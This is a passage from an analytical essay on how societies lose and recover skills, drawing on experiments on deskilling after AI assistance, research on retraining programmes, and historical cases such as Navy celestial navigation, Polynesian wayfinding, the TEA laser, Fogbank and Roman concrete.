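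This is better evidence than the Polish study, because each doctor was compared with themselves and the third series was spread over months, but it isn't conclusive. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last series, and the results for the experienced group are still compatible with a moderate loss. These doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have come to rely on it. And because the researchers averaged each series as a whole, a doctor who did badly for two weeks after losing AI and then recovered could look much like one who never got worse.

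The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes another study, by Okumura and colleagues, as a "reassuring signal" for colonoscopy with AI. For now, the Polish result looks more like a warning about how doctors behave when they switch between working with and without AI than proof that they had lost a skill they would need to relearn.

### The first few minutes without AI

Randomised experiments can separate the effect of AI from changes in the season or the patients, though so far they have used much simpler tasks. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments with a total of 1,222 people. Two used fraction problems and the third used reading comprehension questions. Some participants had a chatbot in a sidebar that could give the correct answer at once. After about ten minutes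 the chatbot disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

The table shows how people did on those last three problems.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI (%) | Solved, never had AI (%) | Skipped, after AI (%) | Skipped, never had AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57 | 73 | 20 | 11 |
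| Fractions, second | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| Reading | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could easily pass that test. In the second experiment, everyone had to solve a problem without help before the chatbot appeared, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 16 percentage points to six. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant, although it was in the reading experiment.

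In the second experiment, 61% of the people with a chatbot said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about as many as people who had never had AI. But people chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for answers may have been less interested in the task from the start, so the results don't show that asking for hints is harmless.

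People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. Some of the gap probably arose because the other group had spent that time practising, with the correct solution shown after each mistake. The rest may come from motivation. Liu and colleagues suggest that people used to instant answers find the same work more tiresome without them. Participants were also paid the same however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to keep trying. Someone whose job or safety depended on the answer might keep trying for longer.

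Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller experiment with people who were still learning, reported in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*. They gave 132 people puzzles that involved working out the order of six objects from clues. The participants worked alone for at least eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without optional AI help, then alone again. The "AI" was a simple simulation that revealed the correct position of either one object or three, for a small deduction in points.

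Most people got better with practice, whether or not they had help. The typical participant improved from 1.9 to 3.4 correctly placed objects per minute. In the final round, people who had been offered the three-object hints did about as well as those who never had AI help. Those offered the one-object hints did somewhat worse, but the difference could be due to chance.

The clearest gap was between people who used the help a lot and people with similar starting scores who had not used it. In the final round, the heavy users placed 4.2 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while the others placed 5.0 correctly and took 78 seconds. But this comparison was not randomised and involved only 24 heavy users. People who found the puzzles hard to learn may have asked for more help, so slow learning could explain both their heavy use and their worse results.

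Another result recalls AccComp. Among people offered the three-object hints, those with low starting scores were more likely than the high scorers to believe they had found a strategy, yet they did much worse once the help was gone. Without AI, weak and strong participants had rated themselves about equally. If help makes people overestimate what they have learned, they may put off asking for training until they have to work alone.

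Wu and colleagues measured how well people acquired a new skill, so their results are more relevant to never-skilling than to deskilling. Liu and colleagues measured an immediate drop in performance. Both experiments ended within about an hour, so neither can show whether people would have caught up after ten more problems or still been behind a week later. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by bringing the same participants back for several sessions without AI and recording how long they took to match the people who had never used it.

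## Training newcomers while experienced teachers remain

Once most former practitioners have retired, a society has to train people who never had the skill. The remaining experts can teach only as many newcomers at a time as they can supervise.

### What retraining programmes achieve

Governments have long taught adults new work, mostly through courses for people who have lost their jobs. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) combined 857 estimates from 207 evaluations of programmes for jobseekers. About half of the estimates were for training, and most of the others were for subsidised jobs or help with job searches.

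In the first year after a training course, participants were on average 2.0 percentage points more likely to be in work than comparable non-participants. The difference grew to 6.6 points in the second year and was 6.7 points after that. Help with job search never raised employment by more than 2 points on average. The benefits of training take time to appear, partly because people often stop looking for work while they are on a course. When Card and colleagues followed the same programmes over time, the effect of training still grew by about three points between the first and second years, so the improvement is not just a result of comparing different studies.

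Only 13% of the training estimates came from randomised trials. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* describes one of the largest such trials, which the US Department of Labor began in 2008 to test its general programmes for adults and laid-off workers. Researchers enrolled more than 35,000 jobseekers in 28 randomly selected areas and, with some exceptions, assigned them at random to one of three groups. The first group could use only the basic services open to everyone at a job centre, the second could also get individual help from staff, and the third could get that help and money for training. A typical trainee started a course about three months after joining the trial and finished it about five months later.

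D'Amico, Dunham and colleagues (2015), in the companion report *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, found that individual help from staff raised earnings over 30 months by between $3,300 and $7,100, depending on the source of the earnings data. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017), in *National Experimental Evaluation of Adult and Dislocated Worker Programs*, call the evidence on training inconclusive but say it suggests that training was not effective. People who were refused the programme's training money could still find a course elsewhere, so the trial tested the value of offering extra funding, which is likely to be smaller than the value of training itself.

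Courses that prepare people for particular jobs have done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised evaluations with 6,465 participants, mostly low-paid or unemployed people without degrees. The programmes taught skills that many employers wanted in industries short of workers, such as healthcare and information technology, and helped people find and keep jobs. Three of the evaluations followed people for at least five years. The table compares the earnings of applicants who were randomly offered a place with those of applicants who were not.

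| Programme | Training | Earnings in year two | Earnings in latest year measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance | 2 to 32 weeks | 14% higher | 12% higher (year six) |
| Year Up | Six months of classes, then a six-month internship | 39% higher | 34% higher (year five) |
| Project Quest | One to three years at a community college | Slightly lower | 15% higher (year eleven) |

Project Quest's students had not yet seen gains in the second year because most were still in full-time education. Being offered a place in WorkAdvance raised the share of people whose latest job was in the chosen industry from 21% to 45%.

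These programmes selected their trainees. Applicants usually had to pass reading and mathematics tests, and the interviews and compulsory sessions before enrolment put off less motivated people. Katz and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work with weaker screening. Aptitude also mattered a great deal among the US Army's returning engineers, so a country that could choose its trainees would probably recover a skill sooner than one that had to take whoever was available.

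Later trials gave mixed results. A manufacturing course in Illinois raised earnings by 28% in the second year, but three healthcare programmes with six to eight months of training produced no detectable gain within three years. People offered a place on the healthcare programmes received little more training than the comparison group, so those trials were a poor test of whether training works.

### Retraining people whose jobs AI can do

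Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, studied people whose previous jobs involved many tasks that AI could do. They compared people who took about 108,000 courses through US government programmes between 2012 and 2023 with similar jobseekers who received only job-search help. Most of these programmes predate modern AI. Trainees from the more exposed occupations later earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches. For those who trained for another job with high exposure to AI, the gain was about $1,040 per quarter.

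The comparison was not randomised, although caseworkers' decisions probably made it partly a matter of chance who could train. It also included only people with earnings in every quarter studied, so it left out anyone who trained and then found no work.

In a revised version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute this mainly to people moving into occupations less exposed to AI. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), many of the exposed trainees had been customer service representatives, cashiers or office clerks, while the least exposed occupations included movers and industrial truck drivers. A clerk who retrains as a truck driver may have adapted well to AI, but such retraining doesn't help society recover clerical skills and, if anything, speeds up their loss.

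More recent work has the same limitation. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026) rates occupations by how well their workers could cope with having to change jobs. In another version of the study, 23.9 million of the 34.7 million workers most exposed to AI have above-average capacity to adapt. That figure is encouraging for their incomes, but it doesn't show how many of them could learn to work without AI.

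Hardly any of this research measures skill. Among the estimates that Card and colleagues collected, 57% measured whether people had a job and 21% measured earnings. The rest measured unemployment or how soon people left it. Someone can earn more after a course because a certificate impressed an employer, or because they got a job that would otherwise have gone to another applicant. People can also learn a skill perfectly without earning more. For example, a newly trained sextant navigator would probably see no rise in pay while satellite navigation still worked.

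Credentials come closer to measuring competence. Per Scholas, a New York provider in WorkAdvance, taught computing skills for 15 weeks to applicants who had passed a selection process. Of those offered a place, 54% obtained a relevant credential, compared with 8% of those not offered one. Adults can clearly learn useful work in a few months, but even on one of the most successful courses, nearly half of those offered a place did not get a credential.

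### Jobs that take years to learn

Retraining courses mostly lead to jobs that a beginner can start within a year or so, but some of the skills a society would miss most take far longer to learn. In the United States, a general surgeon spends four years at medical school after a first degree, then at least five years as a resident, operating under supervision. The American Board of Surgery requires residents to perform at least 850 operations before they can qualify.

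Air traffic controllers spend a few months at the Federal Aviation Administration's academy in Oklahoma City, where they learn the rules and practise on simulators. They then usually need two to three years of training at the airport or control centre where they will work, handling live traffic while a qualified controller sits beside them, ready to take over. Much of what they learn there is specific to the area, such as its routes and weather, so even experienced controllers have to train again after moving to another facility.

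Trainee nuclear reactor operators in the US typically take about 18 months to two years to get a licence, often after working at the plant in another role. They study reactor physics and the plant's systems in a classroom, practise responding to faults in a full-size copy of the control room, and spend several months on shift as an extra member of the crew.

Classroom teaching is the easiest part of these courses to expand. One lecturer can teach reactor physics to 300 people almost as easily as to 30, and a recording can reach many more. Supervised practice is much harder to expand because the expert has to watch the trainee and step in before a mistake hurts someone, so a controller can sit beside only one trainee at a time.

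Trainees also need real work to practise on. A thousand surgical residents need at least 850,000 operations between them. If machines had taken over most surgery, hospitals would have to give some of it back to learners, who would be slower and, at first, worse. This would be harder to justify while the machines still worked than after they had failed, because each patient would be accepting a somewhat riskier operation so that the country had surgeons later.

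### How the number of teachers limits the pace

Suppose that 100 experts remain in a trade that takes three years to learn, and that each can train four people at a time. After three years there are 400 graduates, which makes 500 practitioners in all. If all 500 then teach, there are 2,500 practitioners after six years and 12,500 after nine. The total grows fivefold every three years:

N(t) = N₀ × 5^(t/3)

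Here N₀ is the number of experts at the start and t is the time in years. The second column of the table shows this case, and the other columns show cases with fewer experts or with graduates who are less ready to teach.

| Years | 100 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts, graduates wait three years to teach | 100 experts, graduates never teach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 500 | 50 | 500 | 500 |
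| 6 | 2,500 | 250 | 900 | 900 |
| 9 | 12,500 | 1,250 | 2,900 | 1,300 |
| 12 | 62,500 | 6,250 | 6,500 | 1,700 |
| 15 | 312,500 | 31,250 | 18,100 | 2,100 |

Starting with ten experts instead of 100 delays a country by about 4.3 years (3 × log 10 / log 5) if the number of practitioners grows fivefold every three years. The delay is the same whether the country needs 1,000 practitioners or 100,000. This is surprisingly short given the loss of nine-tenths of the experts, so a country with only a handful left has good reason not to despair.

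The number of practitioners grows much more slowly if graduates cannot teach straight away. A newly qualified surgeon can operate safely on most patients but may not yet know when to let a trainee carry on and when to take over. If graduates need three years of experience before they teach, the original 100 experts must also train the second class alone, and the total after nine years is 2,900 instead of 12,500. By year 15, this country has fewer practitioners than one that began with ten experts but whose graduates could teach at once. If graduates never become good enough to teach, growth stops being exponential, and the experts add only 400 people every three years until they retire.

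A country that needed a skill quickly might let new graduates teach anyway. They may pass on their own mistakes, and their pupils may pass on those mistakes along with new ones. If each generation learned only 90% of what its teachers knew, the third would have about 73% of the original skill. Clear performance tests would help catch this, but many trades don't have them.

The example also assumes that every graduate teaches, although they were trained to do the work. If only one graduate in four became a teacher, there would again be 2,900 practitioners after nine years. Teaching and working overlap in jobs where the trainee helps with real tasks, but an expert supervising four people usually gets less done.

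The age of the last experts matters more than their exact number, because they are indispensable for the first few years but not afterwards. If all 100 retired as soon as the first class graduated, there would still be 10,000 practitioners after nine years, a fifth fewer than if they had stayed. If they retired a year earlier, nobody could finish teaching the 400 partly trained students.

The number of practitioners would also grow faster if each expert could train more people. With eight pupils each instead of four, 100 experts would grow to 72,900 practitioners after nine years. Wartime governments tried this, and AI tutors might take over some of the teaching.

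### The US Navy's return to the sextant

The US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation and later brought it back. The Naval Academy cut its full course in 1998, once satellite positioning could locate a ship to within feet. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that university officer-training programmes stopped teaching the subject in 2000. The Navy dropped it from training across the fleet in 2006. It restored training for ships' navigators in 2011 and returned the subject to the Academy's timetable in 2015, partly because it feared cyber-attacks on electronic systems.

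When the US Navy rebuilt its celestial navigation course, it could draw on people who had never stopped teaching the subject. Associated Press' *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation* reports that the US Merchant Marine Academy had taught it continuously, and that one of its instructors, Timothy Tisch, shared materials to help the Navy. The US Army was still teaching it to its mariners in 2011, as Bridgwater (2011) describes in *It's in the stars for marine operations instructors, students*. The Naval Academy had also kept its sextants.

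A more deliberate attempt to keep teachers available had already failed. In the early 1980s Terry Carraway, a retired Navy captain, founded the Navigation Foundation, partly to stay in touch with former teachers of celestial navigation in case an emergency forced the government to shut down satellite positioning. The foundation had more than 500 navigators at its peak, but it closed in 2002, nine years before the Navy resumed training. Carraway told the Associated Press that the old navigators had all died.

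Teaching the subject again did not immediately restore the skill. The Academy's new lessons lasted three hours. Students learned the theory from slides, homework and a textbook, but did not learn to use a sextant, according to Ocean Navigator. The Navy's school for ships' officers in Newport, Rhode Island, provided 26 hours of classes and sextant practice.

Even this may not be enough for someone who has to find a ship's position in bad weather. GeoGarage's *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (2025) notes that basic celestial navigation returned to more of the Navy's courses in 2017, but argues that people can master it only by practising at sea. It recommends copying a trial aboard the USS Essex, whose crew navigated by the sky for five days. Before the ship deployed, an officer had taught junior officers and sailors the theory and then led a practical exercise with a sextant.

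The Navy is still expanding its navigation training. According to the U.S. Department of War (2026), its surface navigation course grew from five weeks in 2025 to seven and includes sextant practice alongside electronic systems. DVIDS's *Surface Warfare Engineering School Command (SWESC) Great Lakes Trains Navy Quartermasters* (2026) describes instructors teaching celestial navigation to new quartermasters, the enlisted sailors who help navigate ships.

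Fifteen years passed between the first restored training in 2011 and the longer course in 2026, but that is weak evidence of how fast the Navy could have moved. Satellite positioning still worked, so there was no emergency, and officers had to fit celestial navigation in with everything else they needed to learn. The case is better evidence of how easy it is to restart training when another institution still has teachers. These accounts give course dates and teaching hours, but not how many officers could now cross an ocean without satellites.

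### The revival of Polynesian wayfinding

The people who revived Polynesian wayfinding had far fewer teachers. Wayfinders cross the open ocean without instruments, judging their position from the stars, sun, wind, swells and birds. Polynesians settled the Pacific this way, but by the 1970s nobody in Hawaii could still navigate a canoe to Tahiti, more than 2,000 miles to the south.

Hawaii's Polynesian Voyaging Society built a 62-foot double-hulled canoe, Hōkūleʻa, to show that long voyages by traditional wayfinding were possible. Its navigator, Mau Piailug, came from Satawal, a tiny Micronesian island thousands of miles to the west. He had learned wayfinding as a boy in his father's canoe. Adventure Journal's *Mau Piailug, One of the Last Wayfinders, Followed the Stars to Tahiti* (2019) describes how people on his island lost interest in the art after motorboats arrived. By 1976, Piailug,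 in his forties, was the youngest master navigator in Micronesia and seemed likely to be the last. That year he guided Hōkūleʻa from Hawaii to Tahiti.

The voyage showed that a wayfinder could sail the route without instruments, but it did not give Hawaii a navigator of its own. In the Polynesian Voyaging Society's *Ku Holo Mau / Sail On, Sail Always, Sail Forever*, Nainoa Thompson, a young Hawaiian member of the group, recalls realising in 1978 that they did not know enough to repeat it. "We needed a teacher," he writes. Only a few traditional masters remained in the Pacific, and Thompson says that Piailug was the only one willing and able to teach people from another culture. Doing so meant breaking with custom, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Legacy Continues*. Even when experts survive, then, they may not be available to teach. In a modern industry, trade secrets,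 professional rules or reluctance could also keep them from teaching.

Learning at sea was also dangerous. According to Maui Magazine, Hōkūleʻa capsized in gale-force winds and huge swells in 1978, and the lifeguard Eddie Aikau was lost after setting out on his surfboard to get help for the crew. After studying with Piailug, Thompson navigated the canoe to Tahiti in 1980, only about two years after he concluded that the group needed a teacher. He had begun studying the stars on his own before he reached that conclusion.

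Thompson then trained navigators from Tahiti, the Marquesas, Rarotonga and New Zealand, according to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia. In 1985 he set out on a two-year voyage around the Pacific, and in 1999 Hōkūleʻa left for Easter Island, one of the hardest destinations to reach by traditional methods. By the time Piailug died in 2010, aged 78 (Los Angeles Times, *PASSINGS*, 2010), the skill no longer depended on him.

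The navigation Hawaiians regained differed somewhat from what their ancestors had lost. Piailug's tradition came from Micronesia, and he did not know the waters on the route to Tahiti, so he and his pupils had to adapt his methods to a different sky and sea. The revival also produced skilled navigators for only a few canoes over several decades, far fewer than the thousands a merchant fleet would need. A small group of enthusiasts could wait while one man taught another.

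## Recovering a skill from records when its practitioners are gone

By 1978, two detailed books were available on how Pacific islanders crossed the ocean, but Nainoa Thompson still concluded that he needed a teacher. He was lucky that one was alive and willing. For most modern skills, people who hope to relearn them later are counting on records, because written instructions, drawings and film will outlast everyone who knows the work.

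### Copying a laser from the published papers

The best-known study of how much know-how a written account can pass on is the sociologist Harry Collins's study of the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it early in 1970, when nobody else had got much past half that pressure. The parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed their scientists from the summer of 1971, and later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The laser either worked or didn't, so he could easily tell whether a laboratory had acquired the know-how.

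Collins (1974) reported in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and the literature was by then large. Those who succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had one. Even then, their first attempt often failed, and they had to go back and ask again.

People who write instructions leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention. In Collins's example, a teacher showing a class how to solve algebraic equations doesn't add that *x* means the same in chalk as in ink, or on a warm day as on a cold one. Pupils already know such things, and nobody could write them all down. Readers who share the writer's background fill the gaps without noticing, but someone reading fifty years later, trained on different equipment, may not be able to fill them.

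The builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that everyone at the time thought insignificant. In another case, the original laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One British group found this impossible. Another filed the shapes roughly by hand from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. Collins estimated the loss from not knowing this at perhaps six months and £2,000. A record can therefore mislead by implying that the work needs more precision than it does, as well as by leaving things out.

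A scientist at the Canadian laboratory noticed the transformer, and he said he saw it only because of previous experience. Such trained perception is the hardest thing to write down. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans call part of it somatic, meaning that it lies in the body of the person who builds or handles the apparatus. They also hold that people can acquire tacit knowledge only through contact with others who have it.

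Some of the gaps were deliberate. Scientists publish partly to prove that they were first, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show you have done something but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors left without the facts they hadn't known to ask about. Companies have stronger reasons to withhold details. An archive of such papers would look much more complete than it was.

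Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn to build the laser from someone who had all the details but had never built one. This suggests that a teacher, human or machine, that has only read about a craft may struggle to teach it.

There are reasons not to generalize too far from this study. The laboratories could telephone an expert, so nobody had to persist with the papers for years, as people would if every expert were dead. The device was new, and one of its developers said he had four conflicting theories of how it worked. A mature craft might be better understood and described. Collins said that he had chosen a case that suited his argument, and he accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. A British government laboratory and a French one nearly did, and were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version.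 Experienced laser physicists who lacked this know-how could evidently work much of it out.

Western laboratories took almost twenty years to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire's quality factor, which describes how slowly the crystal's vibrations die away. The Russian researchers made the measurement about 1980, and the Western laboratories did not repeat it until the summer of 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. The delay is more worrying because the Russians were alive throughout, though part of it may have come from a lack of trust between the two sides.

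### Can a country forget how to build nuclear weapons?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented in a qualified sense, although people often say they can't be. They reasoned that designing the weapons depends on tacit knowledge as well as on physics. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, that knowledge would die with the people who had it. A country that wanted the weapons back would then have to do something closer to reinventing them than to looking them up.

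Their evidence is mostly historical, and they summarised it that summer in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* The Manhattan Project's physicists had expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too simple, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff. In 1945 a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full backing, yet they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop the original. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, with scientists who had worked on the original, and took even longer.

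MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers in the 1990s. The designers insisted that their computer programs, some a million lines long, did not remove the need for human judgement. Only a few dozen fully experienced designers were left in the country, and the number was falling.

The copying cases are weaker evidence than they seem that missing know-how slows a project. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, so an unknown part of the four years was not due to missing know-how. The British case can be read either way. People who had been at Los Alamos still needed longer than the original project, probably more because Britain was short of factories, money and engineers than because its physicists lacked knowledge.

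Another reply is based on an American experiment of the 1960s. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the Livermore laboratory assigned three young physicists with no background in the field to design a weapon using only unclassified information. They produced a design on paper, but that left out building the weapon, and the Manhattan Project had met most of its surprises in engineering. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that their research does not rule out a crude device.

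Later writers have mostly kept the argument and narrowed it. Some supporters of disarmament hope that states without nuclear weapons would still deter one another, because each could rebuild in a crisis. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes a paper by Ford, who doubts this because relearning weapons design after a long absence can be "terribly hard". Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with unravelling its materials, skills and institutions.

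Even if MacKenzie and Spinardi are entirely right, their history describes a delay of years. The Soviet Union, ruined by war but with a good description of the bomb and a determined government, needed four years to build one. That is far too long in some emergencies, but it is still recovery, which the word "uninvented" tends to obscure.

### The material called Fogbank

The United States has since had to relearn how to make a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that it had produced for certain warheads in the 1980s. In the early 1990s the government decided to stop production and dismantle the plant, because the last warhead programme that needed Fogbank had ended and nobody had yet planned to refurbish the older W76, a warhead carried by submarines. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began refurbishing the W76 and needed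 Fogbank again.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone with production expertise had retired or left. The buildings were gone too, apart from a small pilot plant used for tests.

The agency listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks at the start and made a sensible plan to open a new plant two years before it needed the material, practise in the pilot plant meanwhile, and develop a substitute in case everything else failed. It carried out very little of this on time. The new plant, the first manufacturing facility built on the site in thirty years, opened about a year late after a dispute over which safety rules applied. Work in the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the money went to other warheads, and resumed in 2004. The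 agency shelved the substitute in 2000, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. It had warned against this assumption, "we did it before so we can do it again," in its own review of an earlier refurbishment.

In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems. An emergency effort failed to solve them by September, when the first refurbished warhead was due, and the agency finished that warhead a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million for the substitute, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they had nothing to assemble.

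TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* draws on an article that Los Alamos published in its own journal in 2009. Staff there had reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records, but the new plant's product was purer than the old one's, and the material needed one of the missing impurities to work as intended. The original process had left that impurity in without anyone realising that it mattered, so nobody had written it down or checked for it. The engineers had to revise the process to put it back.

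A retired Fogbank worker probably couldn't have warned the later team, because the original team hadn't known either. The old plant made good material because it kept doing the same thing with the same ingredients. This goes further than tacit knowledge in the usual sense, where someone at least has the skill. Some of what makes a process work may be something nobody ever knew, and people discover it only when they change something.

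Sources disagree about whether the government forgot how to make Fogbank. GAO wrote that the government had lost the knowledge. The NNSA denied this in a reply that appears in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. The NNSA said that it had to build a new production capability from scratch, which is always difficult, and that retirements had only complicated the job. It described the new material as at least as good as the old. The Center read the GAO report as evidence of bad management rather than missing expertise.

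The critics of management have a good case based on the dates. The planners had allowed two years to learn the process in the new plant. The plant opened about a year after the target of March 2005, and the agency said it had been making the material successfully since spring 2008, so learning took roughly as long as planned. GAO noted that the late opening matched the delay to the warhead almost exactly. But those two years were in addition to several years of work in the pilot plant, and they included an emergency programme that involved the design laboratories as well as the factories. That is slow for relearning how to make one material after a gap of under twenty years, with a rich sponsor.

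### Languages without speakers

Collins told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that "science is more about learning a language or culture" than about passing on separate facts. The comparison is meant to show why a manual is not enough, but people have relearned languages from documents, which complicates his argument.

In 1993, Jessie Little Doe Baird, a member of the Mashpee Wampanoag tribe, began a project to revive the language of the Wampanoag of south-eastern Massachusetts, which had had no fluent speakers for more than a century. She had unusually good records to work from. Missionaries and Wampanoag translators had produced a complete Bible in the language in 1663, and many Wampanoag had then learned to write, leaving wills, land deeds and letters. By comparing the Bible with an English one verse by verse, a reader can work out what most words mean and how the grammar works. Baird trained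 as a linguist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to do this, and finished a master's degree there in 2000. A few years later she was raising a daughter who spoke Wampanoag from infancy.

Baird could not learn from the documents how the language sounded, because their writers had used the loose English spelling of the seventeenth century for sounds that English lacks. She and her teachers worked out the pronunciation from related languages, some of which still have speakers. A linguist can often infer how people once pronounced a word if several of those languages have closely related words. The project also had to make up words for things that did not exist in 1663. The Bible and land deeds are also a poor guide to how parents talk to small children or how friends tease each other.

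The revival of Myaamia, the language of the Miami people of the American Midwest, followed a similar course. Its last speakers died around the middle of the twentieth century. The linguist David Costa worked out the grammar from dictionaries that French missionaries compiled around 1700 and from later researchers' notes. He again used related languages to supply sounds that the spelling left unclear. Daryl Baldwin, a member of the Miami Tribe, learned from this work and brought up his children with the language at home.

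Nobody knows exactly how close either language is to its older form. A speaker from 1700 would probably notice an English accent and some odd phrases. Such differences matter less than they would in a warhead component, because a language works if its speakers understand each other, and the new speakers can decide for themselves what counts as correct.

The learners also had many skills that no document had to teach them. They already knew how to speak, hold a conversation, tell a story and ask what a word means, and lacked only one particular language. Similarly, the French and British laser physicists were missing one device but had spent years building others.

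### Roman concrete

Roman builders left harbours and domes that have stood for two thousand years, along with a written recipe for their concrete. Vitruvius, an architect of the first century BC, described mixing lime with volcanic ash. In his account, the builder slakes the lime by letting it react with water before adding the other ingredients.

Small white lumps of lime are found throughout Roman concrete, and researchers long attributed them to careless mixing. In 2023 a team led by Linda Seymour and Admir Masic at MIT examined samples from a Roman city wall at Privernum, south of Rome, and concluded that the lumps came from quicklime, which is lime that has not yet reacted with water. The builders had apparently added it dry, which made the mixture very hot as it reacted. The team proposed that the lumps helped the concrete repair itself. When a crack opens, water runs in, dissolves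 some of the lime and leaves behind a mineral that fills the gap.

They then made concrete with quicklime, cracked it and ran water through it. The cracks sealed within two weeks, while water kept flowing through similar concrete made without quicklime. At the end of 2025, Masic and others reported further evidence from Pompeii, where the eruption of AD 79 had buried a half-finished building site. Workers had left heaps of dry volcanic ash there, already mixed with quicklime.

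As with Fogbank, a feature of Roman concrete that looked like a defect turned out to be useful. This time the written record was misleading, since anyone who followed Vitruvius exactly would have left that feature out. Researchers found the answer by studying the concrete itself with microscopes and chemical analysis, which the Romans didn't have. The researchers also had plenty of time, and no building's safety depended on their guesses.

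It is hard to judge how fully researchers have recovered the Roman technique. A two-week test shows that small cracks can heal, but it can't show whether the new concrete will last two thousand years. The Roman structures people admire are the ones that survived, and they contain no steel to rust, so quicklime may explain only part of their durability. The researchers have also recovered only a way of mixing concrete. Most of what Roman foremen knew about organising a crew and pouring a dome was lost when they died.

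### The Polar Inuit and the kayak

Anthropologists often cite the Polar Inuit, a community of perhaps two hundred people in north-west Greenland, as an example of how a small group can lose technology. In the usual version, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people, and the survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows and arrows, fishing spears or the long entrance tunnels that keep a snow house warm. They had neither written records nor anyone to teach them, and they went without these things until the 1860s, when Inuit migrants from Baffin Island taught them how to make them.

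Much of this rests on the memory of one man, Merqusaq, who had come with the migrants. The explorer Knud Rasmussen wrote down his account early in the twentieth century. Merqusaq said the local people had told his group that their own forefathers used kayaks, but that a disease had killed the old people. The young did not know how to build new kayaks, and they had buried the old people's kayaks with their owners, so they had no example to take apart and copy. The case of Roman concrete suggests that this was a considerable handicap.

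Some forty years later, Merqusaq was repeating what others had told him about events before his arrival, and he gave no date for the disease. The 1820s date is a problem because the British naval officer John Ross met the Polar Inuit in 1818 and reported that they already had no boats. Either the epidemic came earlier, or the kayak disappeared for another reason. The climate was colder then and the sea stayed frozen for longer, so a kayak would have been less useful, and driftwood for its frame was scarce. People who can manage without a tool may not try very hard to reinvent it.

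The Polar Inuit did take up the kayak and the bow once somebody showed them how, which suggests that they had wanted them. If so, they went at least forty years without working out how to build a kayak, even though they knew such boats were possible and a poor hunting season could mean starvation. This is evidence against the idea that a strong enough motive will bring back a skill by itself. However, it is a single case with a doubtful chronology, and a large society with laboratories could spare more people for experiments, provided they knew how to experiment.

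### When records are likely to be enough

Records work best when learners can find out quickly and safely whether they have got something right. A group that builds a laser can switch it on and, if it fails, try again the next day. With each attempt, they learn some of what the author left out. The same group would struggle to recover a skill whose mistakes take years to appear or kill someone.

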